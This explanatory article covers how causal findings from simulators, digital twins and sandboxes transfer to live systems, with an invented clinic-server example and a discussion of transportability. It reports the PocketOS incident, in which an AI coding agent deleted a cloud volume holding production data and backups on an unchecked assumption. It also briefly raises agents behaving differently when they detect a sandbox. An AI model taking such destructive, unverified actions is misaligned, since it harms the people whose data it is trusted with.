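# Transferring causal structure learned in simulators and sandboxes to the real deployment environment

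## Protected quantities, causal graphs and copies of an environment

Transferring causal structure from a copy to a real environment means experimenting on a stand-in for a system, working out from the experiments what affects what, and relying on the result when acting on the system itself. The stand-in may be a program that calculates how the system would respond, or the system's own software running somewhere it should do no damage. Engineers use stand-ins for aircraft and factories, and medical researchers use them for patients. Companies also run AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with software tools) in stand-ins before giving the agents access to live computer systems.

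People use a copy mostly because the real environment contains something they cannot risk. A protected quantity is a variable that must not be damaged or changed. Its owners want to know which actions affect it, but they cannot find out in the usual way, by trying the actions and watching, because any trial that revealed a harmful action would do the harm.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a clinic's servers, which includes installing updates, restarting stalled programs and changing settings when something runs slowly. The protected quantity is whether the nightly backup of patient records completes. The clinic's owners want to know whether restarting the database at two in the morning makes the backup fail. One night would prove little, since backups sometimes fail anyway, but they could have the agent do it on thirty nights and count the failures. However, each failure would leave the clinic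 without a fresh copy of its records that night.

The clinic is invented, but something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*, an AI coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal version of the live system, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and the backups. Railway had documented that backups were stored this way, but the company's founder, Crane, did not know. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reproduces the agent's written explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the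 two environments shared the volume. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its action, though the mistaken assumption it described would explain what happened. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee.

Anyone at PocketOS would have had to delete the live volume to learn by trial that this also deleted the backups. They could have read the documentation, which is how people get a good deal of their causal knowledge about software, but it only helps with effects that somebody has written down.

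### Arrows and mechanisms

A causal graph is a drawing of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y shows that X is a direct cause of Y, meaning that changing X can change Y by a route through no other variable in the drawing. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are drawn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). For example, adding the variable "database online" turns "database restart → backup completes" into "database restart → database online → backup completes". A path is a chain of arrows joined end to end, and an action can affect a protected quantity only along a path whose arrows all point from the action towards the quantity. An influence graph is a causal graph used to find such paths.

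The arrows into each variable represent a mechanism, the process that sets the variable's value from the values of its direct causes and chance. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame level equals the gas level (0 to 3) multiplied by the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), so the graph has an arrow to the flame from the gas level and one from the igniter.

The grill also shows how an experiment can miss an arrow. Someone who turns the gas up and down without ever pressing the igniter will see no flame at any setting, and may conclude that gas has no effect on flames. There is still an arrow by the encyclopedia's definition, which requires only that changing the gas changes the flame at *some* setting of the other variables. A single good experiment can therefore establish an arrow, but ruling one out requires testing every setting or having some other reason to think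 the untried settings would give the same result.

The grill's equations leave out oxygen and are right only while there is enough of it. Anyone who draws a causal graph likewise assumes that everything left out is fixed at a level where the mechanisms work as drawn.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, assume that a mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. They also treat a missing arrow in a causal graph as a factual claim, which can be wrong just as an arrow can. If no arrow runs from Z to Y, the claim is that varying Z leaves Y unchanged as long as Y's direct causes and the chance factors stay constant.

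### Watching and intervening

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and leaves all the others in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside in the right way, so it need not be a human act. A power cut that takes down the clinic's database can count as one. The agent's ordinary commands often do not count, because the agent issues them in response to the state of the servers.

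The difference matters because two variables can be correlated without either affecting the other. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, yet she gets a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and about 12 per cent of the days when she doesn't. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to eat a banana, the migraine rate would be 26 per cent either way (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that distorts what their association suggests about the effect of one on the other.

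The clinic has confounders too. On busy days its programs produce more errors, and the agent switches on detailed logging to trace them. Busy days also leave more new records to copy, so the backup runs longer and fails more often. The clinic's history would then show more failed backups on nights with detailed logging, even if the logging did no harm. The history could just as easily hide a real harm if the agent mostly used detailed logging on quiet nights.

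Randomising the actions would remove the confounding, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how busy the clinic is. But the owners cannot accept randomising on the live servers. The real system provides only on-policy data, which covers just the actions its operator already takes. This data is still confounded and contains nothing about actions that nobody has tried, so the owners need a copy of the system to run experiments.

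### Simulators, digital twins and sandboxes

Copies of an environment differ in which of their parts are real. In a simulator, only the computation is real. A program takes a starting state and a series of actions and computes what would follow, often using random numbers to represent chance. The arrows in its causal graph come from its developers or from fitting the program to data. If the developers of a server simulator did not know that log files can compete with backups for space, and did not learn it from data, no experiment on the simulator will reveal it.

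A digital twin is a simulator built to match one real system and predict its response to actions. The name emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where the system was a flying vehicle and the twin used its sensor readings and the history of its fleet. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that data from the physical counterpart keep updating the model and that the model inform decisions about the counterpart. It reports, however, that several experts told the committee no agreed definition exists. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for simulation-based models meant to predict how a real process will respond to interventions. In both usages, the real ingredient is the data from the system that the twin imitates.

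Cornish and colleagues also define when a twin is "interventionally correct": for almost every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes must have the same distribution as those the real process would produce. The twin has to get the frequencies of outcomes right, even for actions nobody has yet taken, but it need not predict whether a particular backup will complete. They explain that nobody can certify this from observational data of the real process without strong assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders.

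A sandbox runs real software in artificial surroundings. Most of the definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describe programs running in a restricted, controlled environment, and one adds that a sandboxed program usually has no access to the file system or the network. Because the software is real, a sandbox gives better evidence than a simulator about what happens inside a program. A database restarting in a sandbox, for example, goes through the same steps as it would anywhere else, because it is the same program.

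About a program's dealings with everything outside it, a sandbox is much worse evidence, and the reason lies in its purpose. People build sandboxes to stop effects from getting out. Each connection they cut for that purpose is an arrow missing from the copy, and the connections most worth cutting are the ones that lead to things like backups. The builders can put a replica in place of whatever they cut off, but only where they know that a connection exists. (At PocketOS the ignorance worked the other way. An agent at work in the rehearsal system could reach the live one, and the people relying on the separation did not know it.)

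### The clinic's two graphs

The clinic's owners have a sandbox copy of their servers, with the same operating system, database program and backup program, but with made-up patients instead of real ones. The copy lacks one part of the real system, a shared disk that holds both log files and backups. In the copy, logs go to one large disk and backups to another.

The two graphs, in words:

- In the copy, database restart → database online → backup completes. Separately, log detail → log size.
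- In the real system, both of those chains hold, and there is a further one: log size → free space on the shared disk → backup completes.

So in the copy, the causal chain that starts with log detail ends at log size. The owners could run the sandbox for two hundred trial nights, with detailed logging on a randomly chosen half, and the logging would not affect the backup. The experiment would be sound and its finding true of the copy. But on the real servers, the logs might fill the shared disk in a couple of weeks and leave no space for the backup.

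One could say that the copy lacks a variable, or that it has the variable but holds it at a single value, ample space, at which log size makes no difference, just as gas makes no difference without the igniter. The second description is more hopeful because it suggests a repair. The owners could give the sandbox one small disk for both logs and backups and repeat the experiment, but they would first have to know about the real disk. Pearl and Bareinboim's formal conditions for carrying findings from one setting to another similarly assume, in their basic form, that the two settings share one graph.

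### Arrows, direction and size

The owners might hope to carry over three things from the copy: which arrows exist, the direction of each effect (whether it makes a completed backup more or less likely), and the size of each effect. A causal graph contains only the arrows. The grill's graph has an arrow from gas level to flame, but it doesn't show whether more gas raises or lowers the flame, or by how much.

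A copy can have the same causal arrows as the real environment but differ in the effects those arrows represent. In the sandbox, with a few thousand made-up patients, the database might restart in five seconds and clear out stalled connections, so that the backup completes slightly more often. The real database, with millions of entries, might need forty minutes to check its files after a restart, and a backup that starts during that time fails. The path from restart to backup is the same in both places, but the effect has the opposite sign. An owner who carried over only the arrow, and was therefore careful with restarts, would have been fine, but one who also carried over the sign of the effect would have scheduled restarts just before the backup.

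Carrying over only the arrows is a sensible, cautious policy for arrows that the experiments found, but it works less well for arrows they did not find. "There is no arrow" is also a claim about size, because it means the effect is zero whatever the values of the other variables. Taken literally, that is probably false of most actions on a busy server, since nearly anything the agent does takes a little processor time away from the backup. The owners only need to know that no effect is large enough to make the backup fail, but even this depends on conditions that a test may not have covered. Railway's service provides an example. Abdelwahab writes that until the week of the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume through the company's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program was immediate and permanent. Anyone who had tested deletion on the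 dashboard would have correctly recorded that it could be undone.

The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the copy has an arrow that reality lacks, the agent avoids a harmless action and the clinic loses some convenience. If reality has an arrow that the copy lacks, the agent goes ahead and the backup fails. Anyone relying on a copy therefore needs to know when they can infer that an action has no effect in reality from its having none in the copy. In the logging experiment that inference is invalid, and the owners could not have learned this from the results, because a harmless action gives the same results in the sandbox as a harmful one whose path the sandbox lacks. To tell the two apart, they need to know what the sandbox's builders left out or to observe the real servers. If the agent can tell the sandbox from the real servers, the owners also need some reason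 to think that it behaves the same way in both.

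## Running experiments in a copy to find what affects a protected quantity

The clinic's owners are considering having the agent rotate the logs every night, shortly before the backup starts. Rotating a log means closing the current file, compressing it and starting an empty one. To test in a copy whether this affects the backup, they would take the following steps.

1. Choose the variables. The owners list the actions and settings they may want to change, and decide how to measure the protected quantity. "The backup program reported success" and "the backup contains every record" are different variables, and an action could affect one without the other.
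2. Save a state. A snapshot stores everything in the copy's memory and on its disks at one moment, so that the owners can start from that moment again.
3. Set one variable. They make the rotation happen, do(rotation = yes), whatever the agent would have done by itself.
4. Run the copy forward, long enough for an effect to appear. If logs take two weeks to fill a disk, a run that ends the next morning will show nothing.
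5. Compare the protected quantity with its value in a second run, which starts from the same snapshot but has no rotation.
6. Go back to the snapshot, or to a different one, and repeat with the next variable.

The owners could also change a setting on the real servers and wait for the result, though some backups would fail. But they could not return the clinic to last Tuesday evening, with the same patients about to send the same messages, and see how the night would have gone without the rotation.

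### The same night twice

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in disease modelling. A real person either gets a vaccine or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes, but in a simulator they can see both. Similarly, when the clinic's backup fails on a real night with a rotation, it might have failed anyway. If the owners had a simulator, they could run one night twice with the same starting state and random numbers, changing only the rotation. If the backup completed in one run and failed in the other, the rotation caused the difference on that simulated night.

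Pairing the runs also saves a great many of them. Write Y₁ for the backup result with rotation and Y₀ for the result without, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

Sharing the random numbers makes the covariance large, because a faulty network connection then affects both runs on the same night. Suppose the backup fails on 10 per cent of nights whatever the agent does, and rotation makes it fail on another 1 per cent. With 300 unrelated runs of each kind, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of one point. With 300 matched pairs, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Unrelated runs would need about 5,700 of each kind to reach the same precision.

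Giving both runs the same seed may not be enough to match their random numbers. The seed is the starting value for the formula that generates a simulator's random numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. But once one run uses a random number that the other does not, everything random that follows can differ, as *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains.

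Buffalo and colleagues show how this creates a false arrow. Their toy program uses its first random number to determine whether person 1 catches a disease. If so, it uses the second number for the incubation time and the third to determine whether person 2 catches it too. If person 1 is vaccinated and the vaccine works, the program draws no incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 falls ill, although the model contains no route from one person to the other. In the clinic's simulator, a rotation that drew a random number for its own duration could likewise appear to break some backups and rescue others.

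Only the pairing fails; averages over many seeds remain correct, as Buffalo and colleagues point out. To fix the pairing, they propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "network fault, night 12", so that the order of events no longer matters. Somebody still has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. For example, if a patient sees a different nurse in the second run, the modeller must choose whether to reuse the random number that determines infection at that appointment or draw a new one. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling choice that software cannot make automatically. They also suggest testing the pairing with a placebo intervention that only draws extra random numbers. If any outcome changes, the pairing is faulty, but passing the test does not prove that it is sound.

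A sandbox gives its operators less control over randomness than a simulator does, because much of the randomness in real software comes from the timing of disks, processors and network messages, which a seed can't fix. Two runs from the same snapshot can diverge even when nobody changes anything. The operators should therefore start by running identical pairs and counting how often the backup result differs within a pair.

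### No change in 300 pairs

Suppose the owners run 300 pairs, each from a different night, and the rotation never changes the backup result. If the rotation changed the result on a fraction p of such nights, the chance of seeing no change in 300 independent pairs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the owners can put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on the rate. In general, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n.

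A 1 per cent rate is high for something the agent will do every night, because it gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one changed result in a year. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 pairs, which is reasonable in a simulator that computes a night in seconds but slow in a sandbox where a night's backup takes hours.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of night the owners sampled. Three hundred pairs from a single snapshot of a quiet Tuesday give a limit only for that Tuesday. Even a fair sample of ordinary nights will contain few with month-end billing or a nearly full disk. The owners could start some runs from those states, where a small disturbance might make the backup fail. Finding a causal arrow this way takes fewer runs, but the resulting failure rate no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use.

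The limit also applies only to the copy. In the sandbox where logs and backups have separate disks, detailed logging would change the backup in 0 of 300 pairs, and also in 0 of 300,000. Running the extra pairs would make the calculated limit a thousand times smaller without changing the rate on the real servers.

### Effects that need two changes

Say the server has 16 gigabytes of memory and the backup program needs 6. Compressing the old logs takes another 6, and so does rebuilding the database's search index. Either job can run alongside the backup, but if both do, the three programs need 18 gigabytes, and the operating system kills the backup to free memory.

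Both jobs have an arrow to the backup, for the same reason that gas has an arrow to the flame even when nobody presses the igniter. But if the owners start from a snapshot with neither job running and change one thing at a time, they will wrongly conclude that neither job affects the backup. A snapshot with the index rebuild already running would reveal the compression's effect, but the owners would need a reason to choose that snapshot.

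They could instead toss a separate coin for each action in every run to decide whether to include it. In 400 runs, about 100 would have both jobs and lose the backup. About half the runs with compression would lose the backup, and none of the runs without it would, so someone who looked only at compression would still see the effect. The same 400 runs would also test all the other actions. The method becomes less effective as the number of necessary conditions grows. An effect that needs a particular combination of ten on/off settings will appear in about one run in 1,024.

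NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures required three or more. One of its examples is a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has yet found a failure that required more than six factors.

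Testers use this to choose their runs. A covering array is a table of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of factors up to a chosen size. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs include all four combinations of every pair. In a system with a lot of randomness, each of the six would need many repeats. A failed run also contains many pairs, so the owners would need further runs to find which one caused the failure. The NIST figures describe failures that people found and traced to their causes. People would be likely to miss or misdiagnose a failure that needs eight conditions, so the absence of such failures from the record is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

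### Finding the whole graph

The owners may want to find every arrow among N variables, not just the paths to the backup. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that this can take N − 1 experiments if each randomises one variable, but at most log₂(N) + 1 if each can randomise many at once. For 64 variables, that is at most 7 experiments instead of up to 63.

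The saving comes from classifying pairs of variables by which of the two an experiment randomises. If it randomises X but not Y, it shows whether X directly affects Y. If it randomises neither, it can show that an arrow joins them but perhaps not which way it points. If it randomises both, it reveals nothing about the pair, because randomising a variable removes the influence of its usual causes. One can give each variable a different binary number and run one experiment per digit position, randomising the variables with a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in some position, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two variables. A final round of observation, with nothing randomised, settles what remains.

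An "experiment" here means one choice of variables to randomise, with enough runs to learn exactly which variables are independent of each other. The result also assumes that the variables have no unmeasured common causes and no feedback among them. In the clinic's case, if the owners randomise free disk space along with everything else, they cut the path they are looking for, from log size to free space. They should randomise the agent's actions and leave the variables in between alone.

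Engineers often know part of the graph before they begin. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) studies how to choose interventions when experts supply some of the arrows and may be wrong. One of its motivating cases is a cloud company that runs its customers' applications without seeing their code. Such an application may consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, and the company doesn't know which ones call which.

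The interventions in that case are injected faults. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) describes fault injection as forcing a program off its usual path by altering the program or its surroundings. Testers can also use the technique to reverse a fault. For example, if a database query returns nothing in every failed run, the tester makes it return a proper result and checks whether the failure goes away. In *Fault Injection Based Interventional Causal Learning for Distributed Applications*, Wang and colleagues (2023) injected faults into microservices in a staging environment and used the logs to infer how the services communicate. They then used the staging graph to locate faults in production. This transferred causal structure from a copy, but a wrong arrow in that graph sends an engineer to the wrong service, and a graph used to protect a quantity would need to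 meet a higher standard.

### Arrows from logs and from source code

Statistical causal discovery uses conditional independence to look for causal arrows in existing records, without any intervention. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither adds information about the other. In the chain log detail → log size → free space, detailed logging goes with less free space across all nights, but the association disappears among nights with equally large logs. A typical algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, deletes the line between any pair that is independent given some set of the others, and then works out the directions of the remaining lines where it can.

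Observational data often can't show which way the causal arrows point. A chain of three variables produces the same pattern of dependence if all its arrows are reversed, or if the middle variable causes the other two. A variable with two unconnected causes is easier to identify. In the gas grill, gas and igniter are independent of each other, but if the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody has pressed the igniter. Learning about the common effect makes its two causes dependent, which doesn't happen in the other arrangements. The usual result is a set of graphs that fit the data equally well.

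Like the work of Eberhardt and colleagues, the standard methods assume no unmeasured common causes and no feedback, and the clinic's records violate both assumptions. The agent turns logging down when free space runs low, so the arrows between logging and free space form a loop. How busy a day is affects nearly everything, and the records may contain no good measure of it. An action the agent has never taken doesn't vary, so it will look independent of the backup. With short records, the algorithm also tends to lose real arrows, because it deletes a line whenever it fails to detect an association.

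In flow-based programming, developers build software from isolated processes and define every connection along which data passes between them, so each program comes with a graph of its data flow. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* that this graph is a complete causal graph, with no hidden inputs. More common ways of building software keep data inside components, and developers have to reconstruct the connections with tracing tools that may miss some. In a program that processes car insurance claims, Paleyes, Guo and colleagues planted a bug that classified all low-value claims as simple, then used the graph to calculate how much each data stream had contributed to the change in payouts. In one run, the calculation attributed the largest share, 47 per cent, to the stream of simple claims.

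The dataflow diagram shows all the ways programs affect each other by passing data, and only those. The clinic's logging and backup programs send each other nothing, but they compete for a disk. A dataflow diagram has no line for that competition, or for the competition for memory that killed the backup above.

Each source of causal arrows can find things that the others miss. Source code contains paths that run too rarely for any trial to reach. Interventions can expose competition for memory, provided the copy has as much memory as the real server. The real system's logs are confounded and incomplete, but they are the only one of the three sources that reflects the effects of the real shared disk.

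### The graph that the authors wrote

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) provides a simulated robot with building blocks and lets users intervene on every causal variable, including the masses, colours and sizes of the objects. This is possible because the developers built the simulation and know all its variables. In any simulator, an error-free search would recover the causal arrows that the developers wrote, along with any they created by accident, such as the one that ran through the random numbers.

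Researchers can test discovery algorithms on simulated data because they know the true causal graph. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) generates random causal graphs, produces artificial measurements from them and compares the algorithms' output with the graphs. High accuracy in such a test is evidence about the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether any particular simulator has the right causal arrows.

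Searching a simulator is still worthwhile because, although its developers know each rule they wrote, nobody can work out by reading thousands of rules what they do together over a simulated month. The experiments show what the developers' assumptions imply, which may surprise even the developers, but cannot show that an assumption is wrong.

### CREST

A robot that stacks blocks can measure the position, angle, height and colour of every block on the table. A neural network trained on all these measurements may learn to depend on colour by accident, and then do badly when the colours change. *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced CREST, which uses interventions in a simulator to select the measurements the robot needs, and reported a test of the method on a real robot.

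CREST first creates a random scene in a rough simulator and searches for movements that complete the task in that scene. It then changes a single variable, such as the colour of the third block, and repeats exactly the same movements. CREST treats the variable as relevant if the task now fails and drops it if the task still succeeds. In a second stage, CREST finds which parts of the movement have to change with each relevant variable. It does this by searching for a new solution to the altered scene that changes as few parts as possible.

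Lee and colleagues argue that a rough simulator is good enough for this, because it is easier to identify which variables matter than exactly how they matter. For example, a simulator may correctly show that heavier objects need a harder push, but get the friction wrong. Lee and colleagues also assume that the simulator contains every variable that varies in the target environment, which is not true for the clinic's shared disk.

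CREST was first tested on artificial problems with known answers. It detected all the relevant variables in every reported version. When random noise was added to the robot's actions, it also marked some irrelevant variables as relevant, which is less harmful to a protected quantity than missing a relevant one. These results are presented as an upper bound on CREST's performance because the artificial problems suit its assumptions.

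Scenes in the block-stacking task had 2 to 18 blocks with seven variables each, or up to 126 variables. CREST selected five of them, namely the two horizontal coordinates of each of the two blocks involved and the height of the lower one. The paper also derives the same five by hand from the geometry of the task, so the search recovered an answer that was already known.

To test the benefit, they trained networks on half of the possible colours, then moved them to a more detailed simulator that used the other half. Without more training, none of the ten networks that took all the variables as input could do the task there. Six out of ten could when they took only the five selected variables, and nine out of ten could when those inputs were also divided according to the part of the movement they affect.

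The authors then ran each network ten times on a real robot arm with ten blocks on the table. "Close" in the table of results means within 2.5 centimetres of the target, about half the width of a block.

| Controller | Input variables | Close, out of 10 | Stacked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with all variables | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| Network with selected variables | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Selected variables, divided by movement | 5 | 10 | 6 |
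| Solution derived by hand | – | 10 | 10 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between four stacked blocks and six could be chance, but the advantage in getting close is large. The hand-derived solution stacked every block using the same arm and camera, so the networks' failures came mostly from what they had learned about distances. They had learned which variables affect which, but their estimates of the effect sizes were slightly off.

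The crate-opening task shows this more clearly. The robot has to lift a crate's lid to a given angle, with ten irrelevant blocks nearby. CREST reduced 80 variables to six, among them the crate's position and the target angle. The rough simulator modelled geometry but not forces. The target was again a more detailed simulator, with the hinge set to three levels of stiffness. The six variables were enough every time, but the network had to relearn how to use them. Networks with the six variables needed an average of 3.2 rounds of further training when the hinge was light, 7.0 at normal stiffness and 16.4 when it was stiff, compared with 3.9, 12.2 and 27.3 for networks with all 80 variables.

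Dividing the inputs by movement had helped with the blocks, but here it worked worse than using all the variables, except when the hinge was stiff. With a more detailed graph, a copy can be wrong in more ways. Lee and colleagues did not try the crate on a real robot.

### Variables that matter only sometimes

*Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that builds on CREST, describes repeating each intervention several times and using a statistical test to judge whether the results differ. The larger change is to allow the variables that matter to vary from scene to scene. Lee's method, SCALE, runs CREST on each of many scenes, groups the scenes in which the same variables matter, and trains a separate skill for each group.

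With five blocks and 36 variables, SCALE collected 585 solved scenes. The familiar five variables mattered in 272 of them. In 53, the height of the lower block made no difference. In another 15, the angle of the block in the gripper also mattered, for instance because the block did not settle firmly on the one below. The remaining 245 scenes had less common sets of variables, and SCALE left them out of training.

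The separate skills barely helped with stacking. With a linear formula for each skill, the robot succeeded in 90.5 per cent of simulated trials, against 89.9 per cent with a single linear formula using the usual five variables. The skills helped much more when the robot had to push a peg into a hole whose position it knew only roughly. It could find the hole by pressing the peg against one of four nearby walls, and the wall position that mattered depended on which wall it used. SCALE with linear formulas succeeded in 96 per cent of those trials, compared with 63 per cent for a single linear formula given the one variable that CREST selected most often.

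Leaving out rare cases makes sense when training a robot, but someone guarding a protected quantity should keep any variable that mattered in even one scene, at least until further runs from that scene show the effect was noise. Testing the angle of the gripped block in 20 random scenes would probably have shown no effect, because the angle mattered in fewer than 3 per cent of scenes.

Lee acknowledges that someone must supply the method with a simulator and a list of variables that can change independently of each other. Gravity, for example, was not on the list, so no experiment could have found it relevant.

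Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, consider how to choose which changes to make. They prove that intervening on every variable is enough to identify the direct causes of a robot's reward, the score that its training maximises, if the reward depends linearly on the variables with Gaussian noise. The proof does not cover a backup that fails only when two jobs exhaust the memory, because that relationship is not linear. They also conclude that interventions need not be realistic, which is more useful for the clinic. A simulated table can have a texture that no real table has, as long as the texture varies in the simulator wherever it varies in reality. By the same reasoning, the owners could test with a disk far smaller than any they would buy, so that a few hours of logging would have the effect that takes weeks on the real disk.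 They could do this only for features of the real servers that they had thought to include in the copy.

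## When a causal finding carries over to the real environment

The clinic's owners learn about a copy by experimenting on it, but they want to act on the result at the clinic, where they can't repeat the experiment. Medical researchers make the same inference when they apply a trial's result to patients who weren't in the trial, and most of their writing about it lists the ways it can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim instead looked for conditions that make the inference valid. They suspect few people had stated such conditions because explicit assumptions attract criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

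Their theory is about transport, which means deriving a causal claim about the real environment from experiments in the copy and observations of the real environment. Here, those observations are the clinic's records of ordinary operation.

### Selection diagrams

The method starts with one causal graph that covers both environments. Each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two gets a selection node, a square labelled S with an arrow into that variable. The difference may be in the rule that sets the variable or in the chance factors that feed into it. The graph with these nodes added is called a selection diagram.

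Leaving a selection node off a variable is a strong claim that the variable's mechanism is the same in the copy as in reality. Someone with no idea what the copy got right would have to put a selection node on every variable, and could then learn nothing from the copy about the real servers. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than a causal graph of a single environment, but they consider that knowledge necessary to justify any transfer.

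### A busier clinic

Suppose the agent wants to run a clean-up job that deletes temporary files shortly before the backup. In the sandbox, when the job runs, the backup fails on 1 per cent of nights with low load and 20 per cent of nights with high load. Load is high on 10 per cent of nights in the sandbox, so the overall failure rate there is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

The real servers are busier, with high load on 50 per cent of nights. If the backup responds to the job and the load in the same way in both places, the owners should expect a real failure rate of

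0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

Write x for running the job, y for a failed backup and z for the load, and let a star mark the real environment. The calculation is then

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

Pearl and Bareinboim derive this for a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older. Age has the role that load has at the clinic. The selection diagram has a single selection node, pointing to load, and s∗ stands for that node being switched to "real":

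1. P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s∗), by the definition of the switch.
2. This equals Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s∗) P(z | do(x), s∗), which splits the nights by load.
3. In the failure rate, s∗ drops out. The two environments differ only in load, so once the load is known, it makes no difference which environment the night came from.
4. In the load term, do(x) drops out, because the clean-up job doesn't affect the load. That leaves P(z | s∗), which is P∗(z).

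The owners need only a record from the real servers of how often load is high. They don't need data from any night when the job ran there, so the formula is useful for a protected quantity. To find the job's effect, they would repeat the calculation for nights without the job and subtract that result from the first.

The formula also affects which runs are worth making. If the owners sample 300 sandbox nights as they come, about 30 have high load, but these get half the weight in the real estimate, so the 10.5 per cent has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. Starting half of the 300 runs from high-load nights reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points. If the sandbox never reaches high load, the owners have no failure rate for the high-load half of the formula.

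### Separating the experiment from the real environment

The clinic cannot measure P(y | do(x), s∗) directly, because it combines an intervention with the real environment. The derivation put the two in separate terms. Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion is that a causal effect is transportable if one can rewrite it so that selection nodes appear only in terms without interventions. The clinic can then get the values of the terms with selection nodes from records of the real servers in ordinary operation, and the values of the terms with interventions from experiments on the copy.

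The permitted steps in the rewriting are the three rules of the do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995. Each applies only when the graph satisfies a condition:

- One may drop an observation that gives no further information about the outcome, as with s∗ once the load was known.
- One may replace an intervention with an observation where nothing confounds the two variables, so that seeing X = x predicts the outcome as well as setting X to x.
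- One may drop an intervention that has no path to the outcome, as with the job's effect on load.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that these rules are complete, meaning that some sequence of them produces the formula for any transportable effect. Their algorithm finds that formula. If the algorithm fails, it returns the part of the diagram responsible. A better statistical method won't help then, and the owners would have to add an assumption that the diagram doesn't contain, such as that load and the clean-up job never make each other's effects worse.

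### A monitor with a different threshold

Reweighting can also introduce an error. Suppose the clinic doesn't record load itself, only a monitoring program's label of "busy" or "quiet". In the sandbox the label matches the load. On the real servers the label is "busy" on half of the nights, which could be because load really is high on half of them. It could also be because someone set the real monitor to a lower threshold, while true load is high on 10 per cent of nights, as in the sandbox. In that case the failure rate is 2.9 per cent in both places, and the right formula is direct transfer:

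P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by the label would give a false 10.5 per cent.

Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which language skills are associated with age but don't affect the treatment or its outcome. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged to New York if New Yorkers only acquire their skills at a younger age, but not if they differ in age. When age is unmeasured, the data on skill, treatment and outcome can be identical in both cases. Choosing the right formula for transferring the result therefore requires knowing which mechanism differs, and more data on the same variables won't reveal that.

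Direct transfer is also right when the only selection node points to the action. The agent may run the clean-up job nightly in the sandbox and weekly at the clinic, for different reasons, but those reasons don't influence the action in an experiment that sets it from outside.

### A job that overruns

The environments may instead differ in something the action affects. Say the clean-up job endangers the backup only when it is still running as the backup starts. With the sandbox's few files, it overruns on 5 per cent of nights. With the clinic's many files, it overruns on 40 per cent. In both places the backup fails on 20 per cent of nights with an overrun and 1 per cent of other nights, which makes the overall rate about 2 per cent in the sandbox and 8.6 per cent at the clinic. With z now standing for an overrun, the formula is

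P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | x)

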